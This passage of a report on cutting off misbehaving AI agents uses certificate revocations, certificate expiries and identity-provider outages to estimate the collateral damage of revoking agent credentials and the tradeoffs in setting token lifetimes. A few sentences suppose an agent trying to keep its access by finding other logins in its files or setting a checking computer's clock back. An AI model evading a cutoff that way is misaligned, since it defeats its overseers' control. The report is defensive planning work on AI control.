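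DigiCert's case began with an error in how it checked that customers controlled their domains. One way to prove control is to publish a random code under the domain. In one variant the code has to start with an underscore, which DigiCert's system had sometimes left out. The company told customers that the danger was negligible because the code was very unlikely to match a real domain name. A commenter on Rowley's *DigiCert: Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix* (2024), the company's public report, disagreed because some services let anyone create names under a shared domain but reserve those that start with an underscore. An attacker could therefore have used the flaw to get a certificate for somebody else's domain.

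The fault affected 83,267 certificates held by 6,807 customers, and the rules gave DigiCert 24 hours. It first wrote that it didn't expect a delay, and its notice to customers ruled out extensions. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, records what happened instead:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault publicly |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It tells customers that it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
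| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court forbids it to revoke that customer's certificates |
| 30 July, 19:52 | It decides to delay revocation by up to 120 hours |
| 1 August | It gives up sorting the requests and delays for everyone who hasn't finished replacing certificates |
| 3 August, 19:30 | It revokes the remaining website certificates |

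During those first hours, customers in health care, telecommunications and cloud computing said they couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. Most replaced certificates by hand. Some hadn't seen the emailed warning or had taken it for a phishing attempt. DigiCert turned down every request for more time until near the end of the 24 hours, when, after talking to browser makers, it decided that some customers had exceptional circumstances.

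DigiCert then invited customers in such circumstances to apply for a delay and received about 500 requests. Its staff couldn't judge them while also helping people replace certificates, so almost every customer got a delay intended for only a few. According to DigiCert's status page (2024), the revocations might take up to four more hours to appear in its revocation lists and OCSP responses.

DigiCert had good reason to keep to the deadline. As *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out, Google had announced only a month earlier that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, partly because Entrust had repeatedly revoked certificates late. Google told DigiCert that it couldn't grant exceptions, but didn't insist on revocation. It later agreed that customers had faced real difficulties affecting critical infrastructure.

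### The court order

Alegeus Technologies, the customer that went to court, runs websites where employees of US companies manage their health benefits. It asked a federal court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that a judge can grant without hearing the other side. The judge granted it the same day, before DigiCert could reply. The order barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates of Alegeus's websites for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came first.

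CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) reports that Alegeus argued revocation would cut people off from their health-care accounts and expose Alegeus to penalties and lawsuits, while a week's delay would not harm DigiCert. Alegeus also called the deadline "self-imposed", although industry rules set it. The customer agreement allowed DigiCert to revoke, but the court hadn't received all the contract documents. Nobody in court represented the people who rely on certificates being genuine.

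DigiCert didn't contest the order. It helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and on 2 August the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the ban, which it did the next day. The order covered only 72 certificates, and the other 83,195 were revoked late because of DigiCert's own decision, so the order accounts for little of the delay.

It still matters to anyone planning to cut off an agent, because a customer can get a court order that stops a revocation within hours. DigiCert's lawyers concluded that no contract can prevent a customer from asking for one. An authority can prepare by having its contract terms and a statement of the danger ready for a judge. One commenter on DigiCert's report suggested revoking first and notifying customers afterwards. That would leave no time for a lawsuit, but a hospital would also have no time to replace its certificates. The suggestion has more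 merit for a dangerous agent such as the invoice agent, which reads the company's mailbox and might be the first to see a 24-hour warning.

### What the two delays mean for agents

Both authorities had a strict rule and the technical means to follow it, but they broke it once they could see how many innocent users would lose service. Whoever orders a large cutoff of agents should expect the same pressure, and should decide before the emergency which exceptions to allow and who will judge them. DigiCert had no procedure for judging exceptions because it hadn't planned to allow any.

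Neither case shows how much damage timely revocation would have done. DigiCert never worked out how many of the requests were justified, though it later said that few probably were. Also, neither authority faced a known attack. The case for revoking at once would be much stronger if an agent were emptying bank accounts. Let's Encrypt did revoke its 445 riskiest certificates on time. The precedents therefore apply best to wide, precautionary cutoffs in which most of the agents have done nothing wrong.

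Replacing certificates faster would relieve some of the pressure. After 2020, Let's Encrypt set out to develop a way for an authority to tell customers' software to renew early, now called ACME Renewal Information (ARI). DigiCert hadn't adopted ARI by July 2024 and listed doing so as its first remedy. DigiCert has since started monthly unannounced drills in which staff aim to list a given set of certificates within six hours. ARI helps innocent certificate holders get through a mass revocation, but the authority has to exclude the agent it wants to stop, or that agent's software will also get a new certificate.

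### A closed system that refuses unknown certificates

Revocation is hard to enforce on public websites because nobody controls all the browsers. A group of banks, suppliers and software companies could set up its own certificate authority for agents and require every member's service to hard-fail. Revocation would then work far more reliably than on the web. The group could also set its own revocation deadlines, and a fault like DigiCert's would no longer force it to replace its agents' certificates. DigiCert advises customers to keep certificates for other systems separate from those that browsers trust.

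The drawback is that legitimate agents stop whenever members can't get a current list. Suppose the authority publishes a new list every hour, each valid for six hours. Members normally learn of a revocation within about an hour. If the authority's server fails just after publishing a list, members can use that list for six more hours, during which a newly revoked agent can still get in. After that, they refuse every agent. If lists were valid for two hours, the revoked agent would lose access within two hours, but members would have only one to two hours to repair a failed server before all their agents stopped.

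Members can reduce this risk by copying the signed list to several independent servers, since a copy is as trustworthy as the original. Copies don't help if the authority can't sign a new list, so the authority also needs a second signing system and somebody on call at weekends. Every member has to configure the check correctly and test it, because a revoked agent can keep operating if even one service skips the check. The unpopularity of Must-Staple suggests few members would accept hard-fail voluntarily, so the group would have to make it a condition of joining.

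If the invoice agent's bank belonged to such a group, the same rule would apply to the payroll program. A list server failure the night before payday could then delay everyone's salary, even though nobody had revoked anything.

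## Using certificate expiries to estimate the damage

Few operators would test a total cutoff on systems that millions of people use, but several times operators have caused something close to one by forgetting to renew a certificate. When a certificate expires before anyone replaces it, everything that relies on it stops. The operators' accounts of these failures give a rough idea of what a total cutoff would break and how long repairs would take.

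### Why expiry resembles a total cutoff

A revocation notice can be blocked or otherwise fail to reach a service. Expiry needs no notice, because the authority puts the expiry date in the certificate when signing it, and the service can enforce that date using only its own clock.

A single expiry can also stop many systems at once. Other systems directly trust a certificate authority's root certificate, which the authority usually keeps offline and uses to sign an intermediate certificate. The intermediate signs the certificates of individual systems or programs. A service normally checks the whole chain, so when the intermediate expires, every certificate under it fails, even those with years left before their own expiry dates.

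### Ericsson and O2, December 2018

The British mobile operator O2 lost its 2G, 3G and 4G data services at 4.30 am on 6 December 2018, according to the regulator Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage*. The fault was in software from the equipment maker Ericsson that registers phones on a network and sets up their data connections. Ericsson's initial analysis, reported in its *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), found that the main cause was an expired certificate in the software versions its customers had installed.

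The same certificate was in other operators' networks. SoftBank in Japan and several other operators lost service that day, according to Mobile World Live's *Ericsson takes blame for widespread outages*. The Cambridge risk researchers Daffron and Quantrill count more than 11 affected countries.

Daffron and Quantrill estimate that the outage affected 25 million O2 customers in Britain, while ITPro's *O2 outage* gives 32 million. The larger figure probably includes customers of companies such as giffgaff and Tesco Mobile, which sell service on O2's network. Those customers had no contract with Ericsson, and many had none with O2.

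Ericsson restored most of the operators' services during 6 December, but O2's 4G outage lasted nearly 24 hours. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reports that engineers were rolling out the updates by hand. The expiry date had been in the software all along, but O2 would have had to look inside a supplier's product to find it, so an inventory of the certificates O2 requested itself might well have missed this one. O2 later sought tens of millions of pounds in compensation from Ericsson.

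### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

Firefox add-ons are small programs, such as ad blockers, that extend the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, signs the add-ons it approves so that the browser can reject all others. On the night of 3 to 4 May 2019, the intermediate certificate used to verify those signatures expired. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) says this disabled the vast majority of add-ons. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) puts the number of affected users in the millions.

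Users didn't all lose their add-ons at the same moment, because Firefox checks them about every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, according to Engadget's *Mozilla explains why all Firefox add-ons broke at once* (2019). Mozilla used this delay to instruct browsers that hadn't yet run the check to postpone it. Expiry therefore also has a lag, which depends on how often a service checks, and whoever controls the service can suspend the check altogether.

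Mozilla knew when the intermediate certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement, but it hadn't foreseen the effect of the expiry. After an earlier incident, its engineers had stopped Firefox from checking the dates on individual add-ons' certificates. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) says this caused confusion about whether Firefox still checked the dates on the intermediate certificate. It did, and Mozilla's test plan didn't cover what the browser would do after a certificate expired.

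Re-signing all 15,000-plus add-ons would have taken longer than Mozilla wanted and left some users to update theirs by hand, according to Mozilla's technical account. The company instead sent browsers a new intermediate certificate that matched the existing signatures. This quick fix went out in less than 12 hours through Studies, a system for trying out features on users' browsers. Users who had turned Studies off had to let Mozilla collect usage data to get it. In its running log of the incident, Mozilla promised to delete whatever it had collected from them since 4 May. By 9 May a new version of Firefox contained the permanent fix, but people on older versions needed separate fixes.

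### Chromecast, March 2025

A Chromecast is a Google device that plays video or music from a phone on a television or loudspeaker. On 9 March 2025, owners of two older models began to see an "untrusted device" error. Thomson (2025) reported in The Register that Google's intermediate certificate for authenticating these devices had expired at 16:44 UTC, after ten years.

Google announced new firmware on 13 March, and owners were receiving it the next day, according to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025). The rollout took several days. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (2025) notes that a device had to be connected to receive the fix, so Chromecasts left unplugged stayed broken.

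Some owners had restored the factory settings before Google (2025) told people not to. A reset Chromecast has to go through setup again, and the expired certificate also blocked setup. These owners had to wait for a new version of the Google Home app, which reached all users on 20 March, 11 days after the expiry.

### Logitech and Microsoft in 2026

In January 2026, two Logitech programs that control mouse and keyboard settings stopped working on Macs. Logitech's developer certificate, last renewed on 5 January 2021, expired on 6 January 2026, according to PC Gamer's *An expired certificate led to the Logitech app going down* (2026). Users noticed the failure on 5 January, presumably because of time zones. CyberInsider's *Logitech Logi Options and G HUB crashing on macOS* (2026) reports that Macs logged a failed check of the certificate's dates.

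Logitech (2026) announced a patch on its status page on 8 January and marked the incident resolved on 11 January. Each user still had to download and run the patch, so "resolved" can only have meant that it was available. Some people had already tried to fix the program by removing and reinstalling it, and Logitech warned that they could lose their settings that way.

An expired certificate may also have caused a much larger outage on 31 August 2026, which disrupted Microsoft's email service, Teams, SharePoint and several other products. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) quotes an administrator's error message that a Microsoft certificate "is expired". But in the status messages collected in IsDown's *Users may experience issues when utilizing multiple Microsoft 365 services* (2026), Microsoft blamed only a "core authentication configuration". Messageware (2026) calls the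 certificate theory plausible but unconfirmed. Microsoft published a fuller report in September, according to Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026), but the public summary doesn't mention an expired certificate.

The August outage therefore shouldn't count as a known expiry, but it still shows how slow repairs can be. They took about three days, and some administrators couldn't log in to the admin centre, where they would have gone to find the fault or disable an account.

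An outage in April 2026 was closer to a planned cutoff. Chrome stopped trusting one of DigiCert's old root certificates, a change that DigiCert had announced. Microsoft's *MO1281730* (2026) says the company had moved most of its web services to other certificates in preparation, but a small number "were not fully addressed". Those services failed for almost 17 hours. Chrome stopped trusting the certificate before it expired, so this wasn't an expiry either. But it is better evidence about unknown dependants than a forgotten renewal, because Microsoft was looking for everything that relied on the old root and still missed some of it.

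### How long the repairs took

The hours in the table run from the expiry, or from the start of the outage for O2. Some figures are ranges because the operator published only a date.

| Credential | Number affected | Hours to a fix | Hours to full recovery | Did the repair need the broken trust path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate in Ericsson's network software | 25 to 32 million in Britain, and more abroad | Under 20 for most operators | Nearly 24 at O2 | No; engineers installed updates by hand |
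| Intermediate certificate for Firefox add-ons | Millions | About 12 | More than 140, counting older versions | No; Mozilla used Studies, which some users had turned off |
| Intermediate certificate for Chromecasts | Not published | 80 to 110 | About 265, counting reset devices | Only for reset devices, which couldn't complete setup |
| Logitech's developer certificate | Not published; Macs only | At most about 80 | Unknown; Logitech closed the incident after about 150 | The programs wouldn't start, so users ran a separate installer |

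In all four cases, restoring access took longer than cutting it off. Users lost access at once, or within a day for Firefox, and the last of them waited between one and eleven days to get it back. O2 recovered fully the fastest, in a case where the faulty software ran on equipment that a few operators controlled. The other recoveries depended on millions of separate devices, some of which were switched off and some of which their owners had to fix themselves. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but someone planning a wide cutoff could reasonably allow a day to restore dependent systems that the operator can update itself, and a week or more for those that their owners have to fix.

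Recovery also depends heavily on whether the repair has to pass the check that failed. Mozilla recovered quickly because it had another way to reach most browsers. If it could only have sent the fix as an ordinary add-on signed with the expired certificate, Firefox would have rejected the fix too. Before a company revokes an agent's credentials, it should make sure the tools for issuing new ones don't depend on the same credentials or authority.

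### How common certificate outages are

Famous failures are a poor guide to the usual damage, because expiries that break little rarely make the news. *Service Incident September 22 2025* (Zendesk, 2025) describes a more ordinary case at Zendesk, which sells customer-support software. An expired certificate stopped some customers' incoming email from 03:59 to 12:44 UTC, and Zendesk received 29 support tickets. The company posted its first notice after more than three hours and didn't announce that it had found the cause until 11:40. The outage ended about an hour later, so Zendesk seems to have spent most of it finding the cause.

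Surveys suggest that such outages are common. ITPro's *Microsoft Exchange admin portal taken offline due to expired certificate* reports a 2021 finding by the certificate-management company Keyfactor that 88% of companies had experienced an unplanned outage of this kind within two years. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline from a newer survey by DigiCert. Both companies sell products meant to prevent these failures, so they benefit if customers find the numbers alarming. Like the survey figures for agent incidents, the 88% doesn't separate minor cases from serious ones, and the $250,000 headline doesn't show what a failure usually costs.

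The industry's move to shorter certificate lifetimes will change these rates, though it isn't clear in which direction. A company that has to renew every few weeks will probably automate renewal, whereas the person who last renewed a ten-year certificate may have left by the time it expires. But short lifetimes don't prevent mistakes by themselves. In June 2026 Microsoft let the certificate lapse on a site that administrators use to test their connection to its services. That certificate had lasted only six months, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

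### From an accident to a deliberate cutoff

The damage from a cutoff is roughly each dependant's loss per hour multiplied by its hours without service, summed over all dependants. Certificate expiries mainly help to estimate the hours. The loss per hour is harder to compare across services as different as mobile data and a purchasing agent.

A planned cutoff should be quicker to repair in one respect, because the people who ordered it know the cause. Knowing the cause could have saved Zendesk several hours. The people planning a cutoff can also prepare replacement credentials in advance, but this helps only if the replacements reach everyone who needs them. Mozilla had a replacement certificate before the old one expired, and its users still lost their add-ons.

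In one respect, a deliberate cutoff is harder to repair than an expiry. The operator can send everyone the same update after an expiry because everyone should be restored. After a cutoff, somebody has to decide case by case which dependants are innocent and restore them while keeping the dangerous agent out. In 2024, DigiCert's staff found they couldn't make case-by-case decisions on about 500 requests to delay revocation.

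People who haven't heard about the cutoff may also undo it. Chromecast and Logitech customers tried to repair their equipment before they knew what had happened. Similarly, an employee who sees that the invoice agent can't connect to the bank might request a new certificate for it. Whoever orders the cutoff should immediately tell the people who look after the agent, and ask the certificate authority not to issue a replacement without approval.

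These expiries are evidence about the collateral outages a cutoff could cause, but not about whether it would stop an agent that was trying to keep its access. A Chromecast can't look for another login when its certificate fails, but an agent might find one in the files it can read. If the agent controlled the computer that checked the certificate, it could also set that computer's clock back to before the expiry date.

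Agents also leave different kinds of damage behind than phones and browsers do. When a phone loses its data connection, its owner usually waits and tries again. An agent may stop halfway through a job. For example, it may mark an invoice as paid just before the bank refuses the payment. After access returns, somebody has to find these cases, or the company will miss some payments and perhaps make others twice.

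### If the invoice agent's certificate expired

Suppose nobody renews the invoice agent's bank certificate and it expires at midnight on Monday. The monthly payroll program uses the same certificate. The table lists what would happen, assuming the bank checks the expiry date each time a program connects.

| What is affected | What happens | What the company must reissue or redo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's new payment orders | The bank refuses them from Tuesday, apart from any sent over a connection that is already open | A new key and certificate after an accident; nothing after a deliberate cutoff, until someone clears the agent |
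| Payroll | Nothing until the program next connects, when the bank refuses the salary payments | A key and certificate of its own, which the bank may have to register |
| Any access tokens the bank has tied to the certificate | They stop being usable | New tokens for the payroll program, tied to its new certificate |
| Payments the bank has already accepted, including Tuesday's transfer | They go ahead | Nothing, unless the company wants the bank to withdraw them |
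| The mailbox, accounting system and model | They keep working, so the agent goes on preparing payments that it can't send | A check for invoices wrongly marked as paid, and for duplicate orders |

The payroll failure would be the most expensive and the last to appear. O2's customers noticed a problem within hours, but if payday is three weeks away, nobody will notice the payroll problem until then. The company might conclude on Wednesday that the expiry had done little harm, then find on payday that it needs a new certificate that afternoon. To estimate the damage from a cutoff, the company has to watch for at least one full cycle of the least frequent job that uses the credential.

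The damage would spread much further if the certificate authority's intermediate certificate expired instead. Every company whose certificate it had signed would lose its connection to the bank at midnight, and the invoice agent's owner would have to wait for help while the authority dealt with all of them.

Mozilla's experience suggests that the company can run a simple test by setting the clock past the certificate's expiry date on a copy of the payroll program that can't move real money, then seeing what fails. This covers the company's own software but not the bank's, so the company should also ask whether the bank has a test system where it can try an expired certificate.

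The next scheduled renewal is a more realistic rehearsal. The company gives the agent and the payroll program separate new certificates a few weeks early, then lets the old shared one expire while staff are on duty. Anything that fails at that point was missing from the inventory. The company can fix it without an emergency, and can later revoke the agent's certificate without stopping the payroll.

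## Setting how long credentials last: evidence from identity-provider outages

A certificate may go months or years without renewal, but an agent's access token often lasts only an hour. A short lifetime helps in a cutoff because the agent loses access soon after the identity provider stops renewing its token. It also means that an outage at the identity provider cuts off every legitimate agent just as quickly. Someone has to choose the lifetime in advance, and past outages are the best evidence for that choice.

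### The signing key that Microsoft removed by mistake

Services verify tokens with public keys that the identity provider publishes. If the provider removes a key from its list, services stop trusting every token signed with the matching private key. Microsoft accidentally removed a key from Azure Active Directory (now Entra) on 15 March 2021.

Microsoft replaces its signing keys regularly, and an automated system removes the old ones. Engineers had marked one key "retain" because a migration between clouds still depended on it. According to Microsoft's *Preliminary RCA* (2021), a bug caused the system to ignore the mark and remove the key at 19:00 UTC. As services downloaded the new list of keys, they began rejecting tokens signed with the missing one. Users lost access to Teams, Exchange, SharePoint and the Azure administration portal, along with other companies' applications that relied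 on the same logins.

Microsoft restored the key at 21:05, about two hours into the outage, but services that had stored the faulty list kept using it until they refreshed their copies. Some of Microsoft's own storage systems recovered only after engineers forced them to discard their copies. The outage ended at 09:25 the next morning, about twelve hours after Microsoft restored the key.

Snowflake, which runs databases for other companies, partly on Azure, had to wait for these repairs. Its customers couldn't connect through Azure Active Directory from 19:15 UTC. Snowflake's *Multiple AZURE Regions* (2021) first reported that problem solved at 03:31, more than six hours after Microsoft restored the key. Snowflake's replication service, which also needed Azure's key store and storage, didn't recover until 10:43, over an hour after Microsoft's outage officially ended. iTnews' *Wrongly removed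 key caused Azure Active Directory outage* reports that a synchronisation fault after the outage also moved customers' files out of shared folders and into recycle bins.

An operator could deliberately remove a signing key to cut off every token signed with it. This would work even at services that don't check individual tokens with the identity provider. But it would lock out employees as well as agents, unless the identity provider signed agents' tokens with a separate key. Services that had stored the old list of keys would keep admitting the agent until they refreshed the list. When the operator restored the key, services would again accept every unexpired token signed with it, including the dangerous agent's.

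Microsoft had already added safeguards for introducing a new key, but the safeguards for removing one weren't due until the middle of the year. The Stack (2021) reports that most management functions of Azure Active Directory were also offline, and quotes an IT manager who had heard from Microsoft's support staff that they couldn't retrieve customer data. An administrator who discovered a dangerous agent that evening might have been unable to revoke its access.

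### Google's 47 minutes

Google's identity system failed on 14 December 2020, even though no one had removed a key. The outage lasted from 03:46 to 04:33 Pacific time, according to Google's times as quoted in The Interface's *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (2020). The fault was in the User ID Service, which keeps an identifier for every Google account and handles login credentials.

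In October Google had moved this service to a new system for allocating computing resources, but had left parts of the old system in place. Those parts wrongly reported that the service was using no resources. When a grace period ended, automated software cut the service's allowance, and the service could no longer keep its account data up to date. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* explains that, for security reasons, Google had designed the service to reject requests when its data is out of date. Old data might still show a revoked login as valid.

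Google couldn't verify that requests came from logged-in users, so nearly all requests that needed a login returned errors. *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (Bergen and Grant, 2020) reports that only about 15% of requests to Google's cloud storage failed, presumably because the others didn't depend on the User ID Service.

### How the lifetime trades one failure for another

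Suppose each token lasts for time T and an agent renews its token when time r remains, so the agent renews every T − r. If the agents' renewals are evenly spread, the time left on the tokens in use at any moment is uniformly distributed between r and T.

When the company revokes an agent's access, the identity provider stops renewing its token. At a service that checks only the signature and expiry date, the agent keeps access for as long as its current token lasts:

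average lag = (T + r) ÷ 2

longest lag = T

Now suppose that the identity provider can't issue tokens to anyone for a time D. An agent whose token has more than D left gets through the outage, and the others stop when their tokens run out. If D lies between r and T:

share of agents that stop = (D − r) ÷ (T − r)

If D is shorter than r, no agent stops. If D is longer than T, they all do.

The table uses Google's 47 minutes as D and assumes that agents renew at the last moment, so r is zero.

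| Token lifetime | Agents that stop | Average work lost per agent | Average lag after a revocation | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | All | 44.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | About 78% | 18.4 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 24 hours | About 3% | Under 1 minute | 12 hours | 24 hours |

Renewing early works better than these. If agents renew one-hour tokens every ten minutes, each token always has at least 50 minutes left, so a 47-minute outage stops no agents. The longest lag is still an hour, but the average rises from 30 minutes to 55. The identity provider also has to issue six times as many tokens.

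Even with early renewal, a company has to trade surviving outages against stopping agents quickly. For every agent to keep working through an outage of length D, each token must always have at least D left, including the token of an agent the company has just revoked. A company that relies on expiry alone to stop an agent within five minutes can't also keep its agents running through a 47-minute outage. Heartbeat credentials, which last only seconds, have the same limit.

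The better lifetime depends on what the agents do. If the company with 40 agents has one 47-minute outage and one cutoff in a year, moving from five-minute to one-hour tokens saves about 26 minutes of work per agent in the outage, or 17 hours across all 40. It also gives the dangerous agent 27.5 more minutes of access on average. The longer lifetime is therefore better only if an hour of that agent's misbehaviour does less harm than losing about 38 hours of an ordinary agent's work. That is probably true of an agent that writes reports, but an agent that pays invoices could do more harm than that with a single payment.

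### Outages in which a longer lifetime doesn't help

These formulas describe a failure that only stops tokens from being issued, but in both large outages, verification failed. In March 2021, services rejected tokens that were far from expiring because the key that verified them was gone. In December 2020, Google couldn't verify requests from people who had already logged in. In either outage, a 24-hour token would have failed as quickly as a five-minute one.

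Some later failures at AI providers fit the formulas better. On 21 July 2026, database restarts stopped some people from logging in to ChatGPT, OpenAI's developer platform and its coding agent Codex, first for 22 minutes and later for another 10. OpenAI (2026) reports that people already signed in could keep using ChatGPT, and that the failure didn't directly affect programs' requests to its models. On 11 March 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code couldn't sign in or renew a login for almost three hours, but API requests worked normally, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). Logging out was affected too, so a user who wanted to end a session might have had to wait. During another failure on 15 April, people already logged in to Claude Code could use it while new logins still failed, according to Anthropic's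 *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026).

In an earlier outage, on 28 August 2025, a slow database made about 69% of OpenAI login attempts fail for 64 minutes. OpenAI (2025) says a small fraction of logged-in users may also have lost access because they couldn't renew their tokens. During the outage, engineers moved traffic to other machines and lengthened the life of access tokens so fewer users needed to renew them. This is a sensible repair, but it also delays any cutoff in the following hours. Whoever makes such a change should tell the people responsible for cutoffs, and somebody has to change it back.

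Other failures also hit people who already had access:

- On 28 April 2026, Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) reported authentication errors on API requests as well as logins. The incident lasted 78 minutes.
- On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration disrupted logins and conversations at OpenAI for 51 minutes. Engineers reversed it, but an automated system applied it again and caused another 34 minutes of trouble, as OpenAI (2026) explains. If a company blocks an agent by changing a configuration, its own automation could undo the block in the same way.
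- On 19 August 2026, two incompatible configurations caused 29 minutes of errors. OpenAI (2026) says that some signed-in users couldn't start or continue conversations, because the same systems verify both logins and requests.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these seven incidents, because the two companies chose which incidents to explain. Four mainly prevented new logins or renewals and three also disrupted existing access, so a company should prepare for both. The invoice agent's API key needs no renewal, so the agent could have kept using a similar key at Anthropic on 11 March, but it would have had trouble on 28 April.

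Google Cloud had a broader authorisation failure on 12 June 2025. Service Control, the component that failed, authorises every API request, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025). A policy change with blank fields made it crash repeatedly. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report that the change spread worldwide "within seconds", so the failure wasn't confined to one region. Virtual machines and data streams already running were not directly affected, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*. They could continue because they didn't need a new decision from Service Control.

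### When everyone renews at once

The formulas also assume that renewals are evenly spread. If all 40 agents start at nine o'clock with one-hour tokens, they all renew at ten. A 47-minute outage that begins at 9.05 stops none of them, while one that begins at 9.30 stops all 40. The average share stopped over many outages is still 78%, but any single outage stops either every agent or none. Adding a random delay to each agent's first renewal spreads the renewals out.

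Bunched requests can also cause an outage. In another accidental cutoff, on 2 February 2026, an automated job at Microsoft blocked anonymous access to the wrong storage accounts, which virtual machines needed during installation. Engineers restored access region by region, and in two regions the waiting work resumed all at once. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that the surge overwhelmed the service that issues tokens for Azure's managed identities.

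Programs that failed to get a token automatically retried, which added to the load. The routing system then sent the retries from the eastern United States to the western region and overloaded that too. Engineers added capacity twice without success. At 03:55 UTC they began taking all traffic off the service to let its machines recover, and half an hour later they started gradually letting requests back in. The failure lasted from 00:08 to 06:05 on 3 February. An outage of that length would stop every agent with one-hour tokens, and about a quarter of agents that renew 24-hour tokens at the last moment.

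Restoring access after a wide cutoff could produce the same surge. The agents' software should wait longer after each failed attempt, with some randomness in the length of each wait, and the identity provider needs a way to limit how many requests it accepts.

### Backup authentication

Microsoft has run a backup login system for Entra since 2021. Virtualization Review (2026) describes it as completely separate, with its own infrastructure and network paths. While Entra works normally, the backup stores information about successful logins. If Entra fails, the backup uses this information to issue new tokens.

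The backup serves only users who have logged in with the same application on the same device within the past three days and whose access hasn't been revoked since. It doesn't start new sessions or serve guests from other organisations. It can still cover most demand, because more than 90% of Entra's logins renew existing sessions, according to Microsoft. The backup therefore protects against failures in issuing tokens without requiring tokens to last longer. It didn't help in March 2021, because it could issue tokens but services couldn't verify them.

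The backup covers agents that use managed identities, but not those that use the ordinary application identities companies register for their own software. *Microsoft Entra resilience update* (Abdo, 2024) described a plan to extend the backup to customers' workloads in the second half of 2025, but Microsoft's documentation still lists these application identities as unprotected. During an outage, an agent that logs in with such an identity would stop working once its token expired.

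The backup can also delay cutting off an agent that acts as an employee. It receives the same revocation notices as other services, so it refuses a user whose sessions an administrator has explicitly revoked. But it doesn't receive recent changes to a user's groups, roles, location or risk rating, and uses the data Entra had when the session began. If an administrator removes the employee's role during an outage, the agent may keep its access. The backup also can't run a new check on whether an authority has revoked a certificate, and Microsoft advises administrators who revoke a certificate to revoke the session as well.

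A company can require Entra to refuse access when it can't evaluate a policy with current data, which Microsoft calls disabling "resilience defaults". This can shut out many more people than the company intended. If the policy applies to a group, Entra's backup system can't tell who belongs to the group, so it refuses everyone who tries to use the application, including non-members. Microsoft suggests naming individual users in the policy instead. Customers can't test this behavior themselves, because Microsoft runs the tests and doesn't include every customer each month.

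Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about sign-in frequency rules, which companies can use to limit how long tokens last. Its overview lists them among the controls that don't support backup authentication, but its page on outage settings says that the backup extends sessions despite them. A company should assume that an outage could lengthen the agent's access until it has seen otherwise in its own logs.

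All this depends on an administrator being able to record the revocation while the main system is failing. On 22 December 2025, Entra's service for granting temporary administrator roles failed for more than ten hours. Some customers couldn't remove roles manually, but Microsoft reports that roles still expired on schedule. This is the best argument for short lifetimes in an emergency that coincides with an outage, because expiry doesn't depend on the administrator's controls working.

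### Stored tokens and stored answers

Azure also protects managed identities from outages by storing their tokens for about 24 hours. Microsoft (2025) says stored tokens prevented any loss of access when a configuration error cut Entra off from one of its internal databases.

The drawback is the long lag shown in the table's 24-hour row. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* say that a customer can't force Azure to replace one of these tokens early, so removing an agent from a group may take several hours to take effect. Deleting the identity doesn't cancel its tokens either. Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions* explain that some services look up the identity and refuse it if they can't find it, but Azure's own access-control system for resources accepts the token until it expires. Entra Diff's *Managed Identities Faq* (2026),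 which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the documentation still said this in September 2026.

Microsoft recommends giving permissions directly to the managed identity instead of through a group, because changes then take effect faster. The stored token contains the group membership, but a service can look up a direct permission when the request arrives. To cut off an agent, the administrator should remove its direct permissions at each resource as well as deleting its identity, and test beforehand how long the cutoff takes.

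An operator who clears stored account data to enforce a revocation quickly should clear only the entries of the agent being cut off, because clearing everything can contribute to an outage. This happened on 29 September 2026 at the Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. A routine update in Sweden cleared one service's stored account information at the busiest time of day. Two further defects made most lookups bypass the store, and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that requests to the system behind it rose to about 20 times their normal level. Customers had trouble reaching the models for almost six hours.

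The longer a stored copy remains valid, the longer it can protect users during an outage. In February 2025, Microsoft accidentally removed internet address records that some Entra logins needed. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) reports that the failure spread gradually as stored copies of the records expired after five minutes. A five-minute delay would be excellent for revoking credentials, but it did little for users in an outage that took nearly two hours to mostly repair.

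Stored data and slow deletion can hide the effects of a revocation, as happened at Cloudflare on 21 March 2025. Engineers were replacing the credentials that Cloudflare's file storage service uses to reach its own disks. They installed the new credentials on a test copy of the service by mistake, then deleted the old ones at 20:37 UTC. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, reports that errors began only at 21:38, because the deletion took time to spread. From then on, every write failed but only about 35% of reads did, because many of the others were served from stored copies.

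The gradual decline misled the engineers, who first suspected that the new credentials were spreading too slowly. They took 58 minutes to find the mistake and nine more to correct it. Cloudflare now records the last characters of the credential in use, and its engineers must confirm that the new one is working before they delete the old one. A company preparing to replace a shared credential with separate ones could do the same, and could also use the log to check whether an agent still had access after its credential was revoked.

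### Emergency accounts

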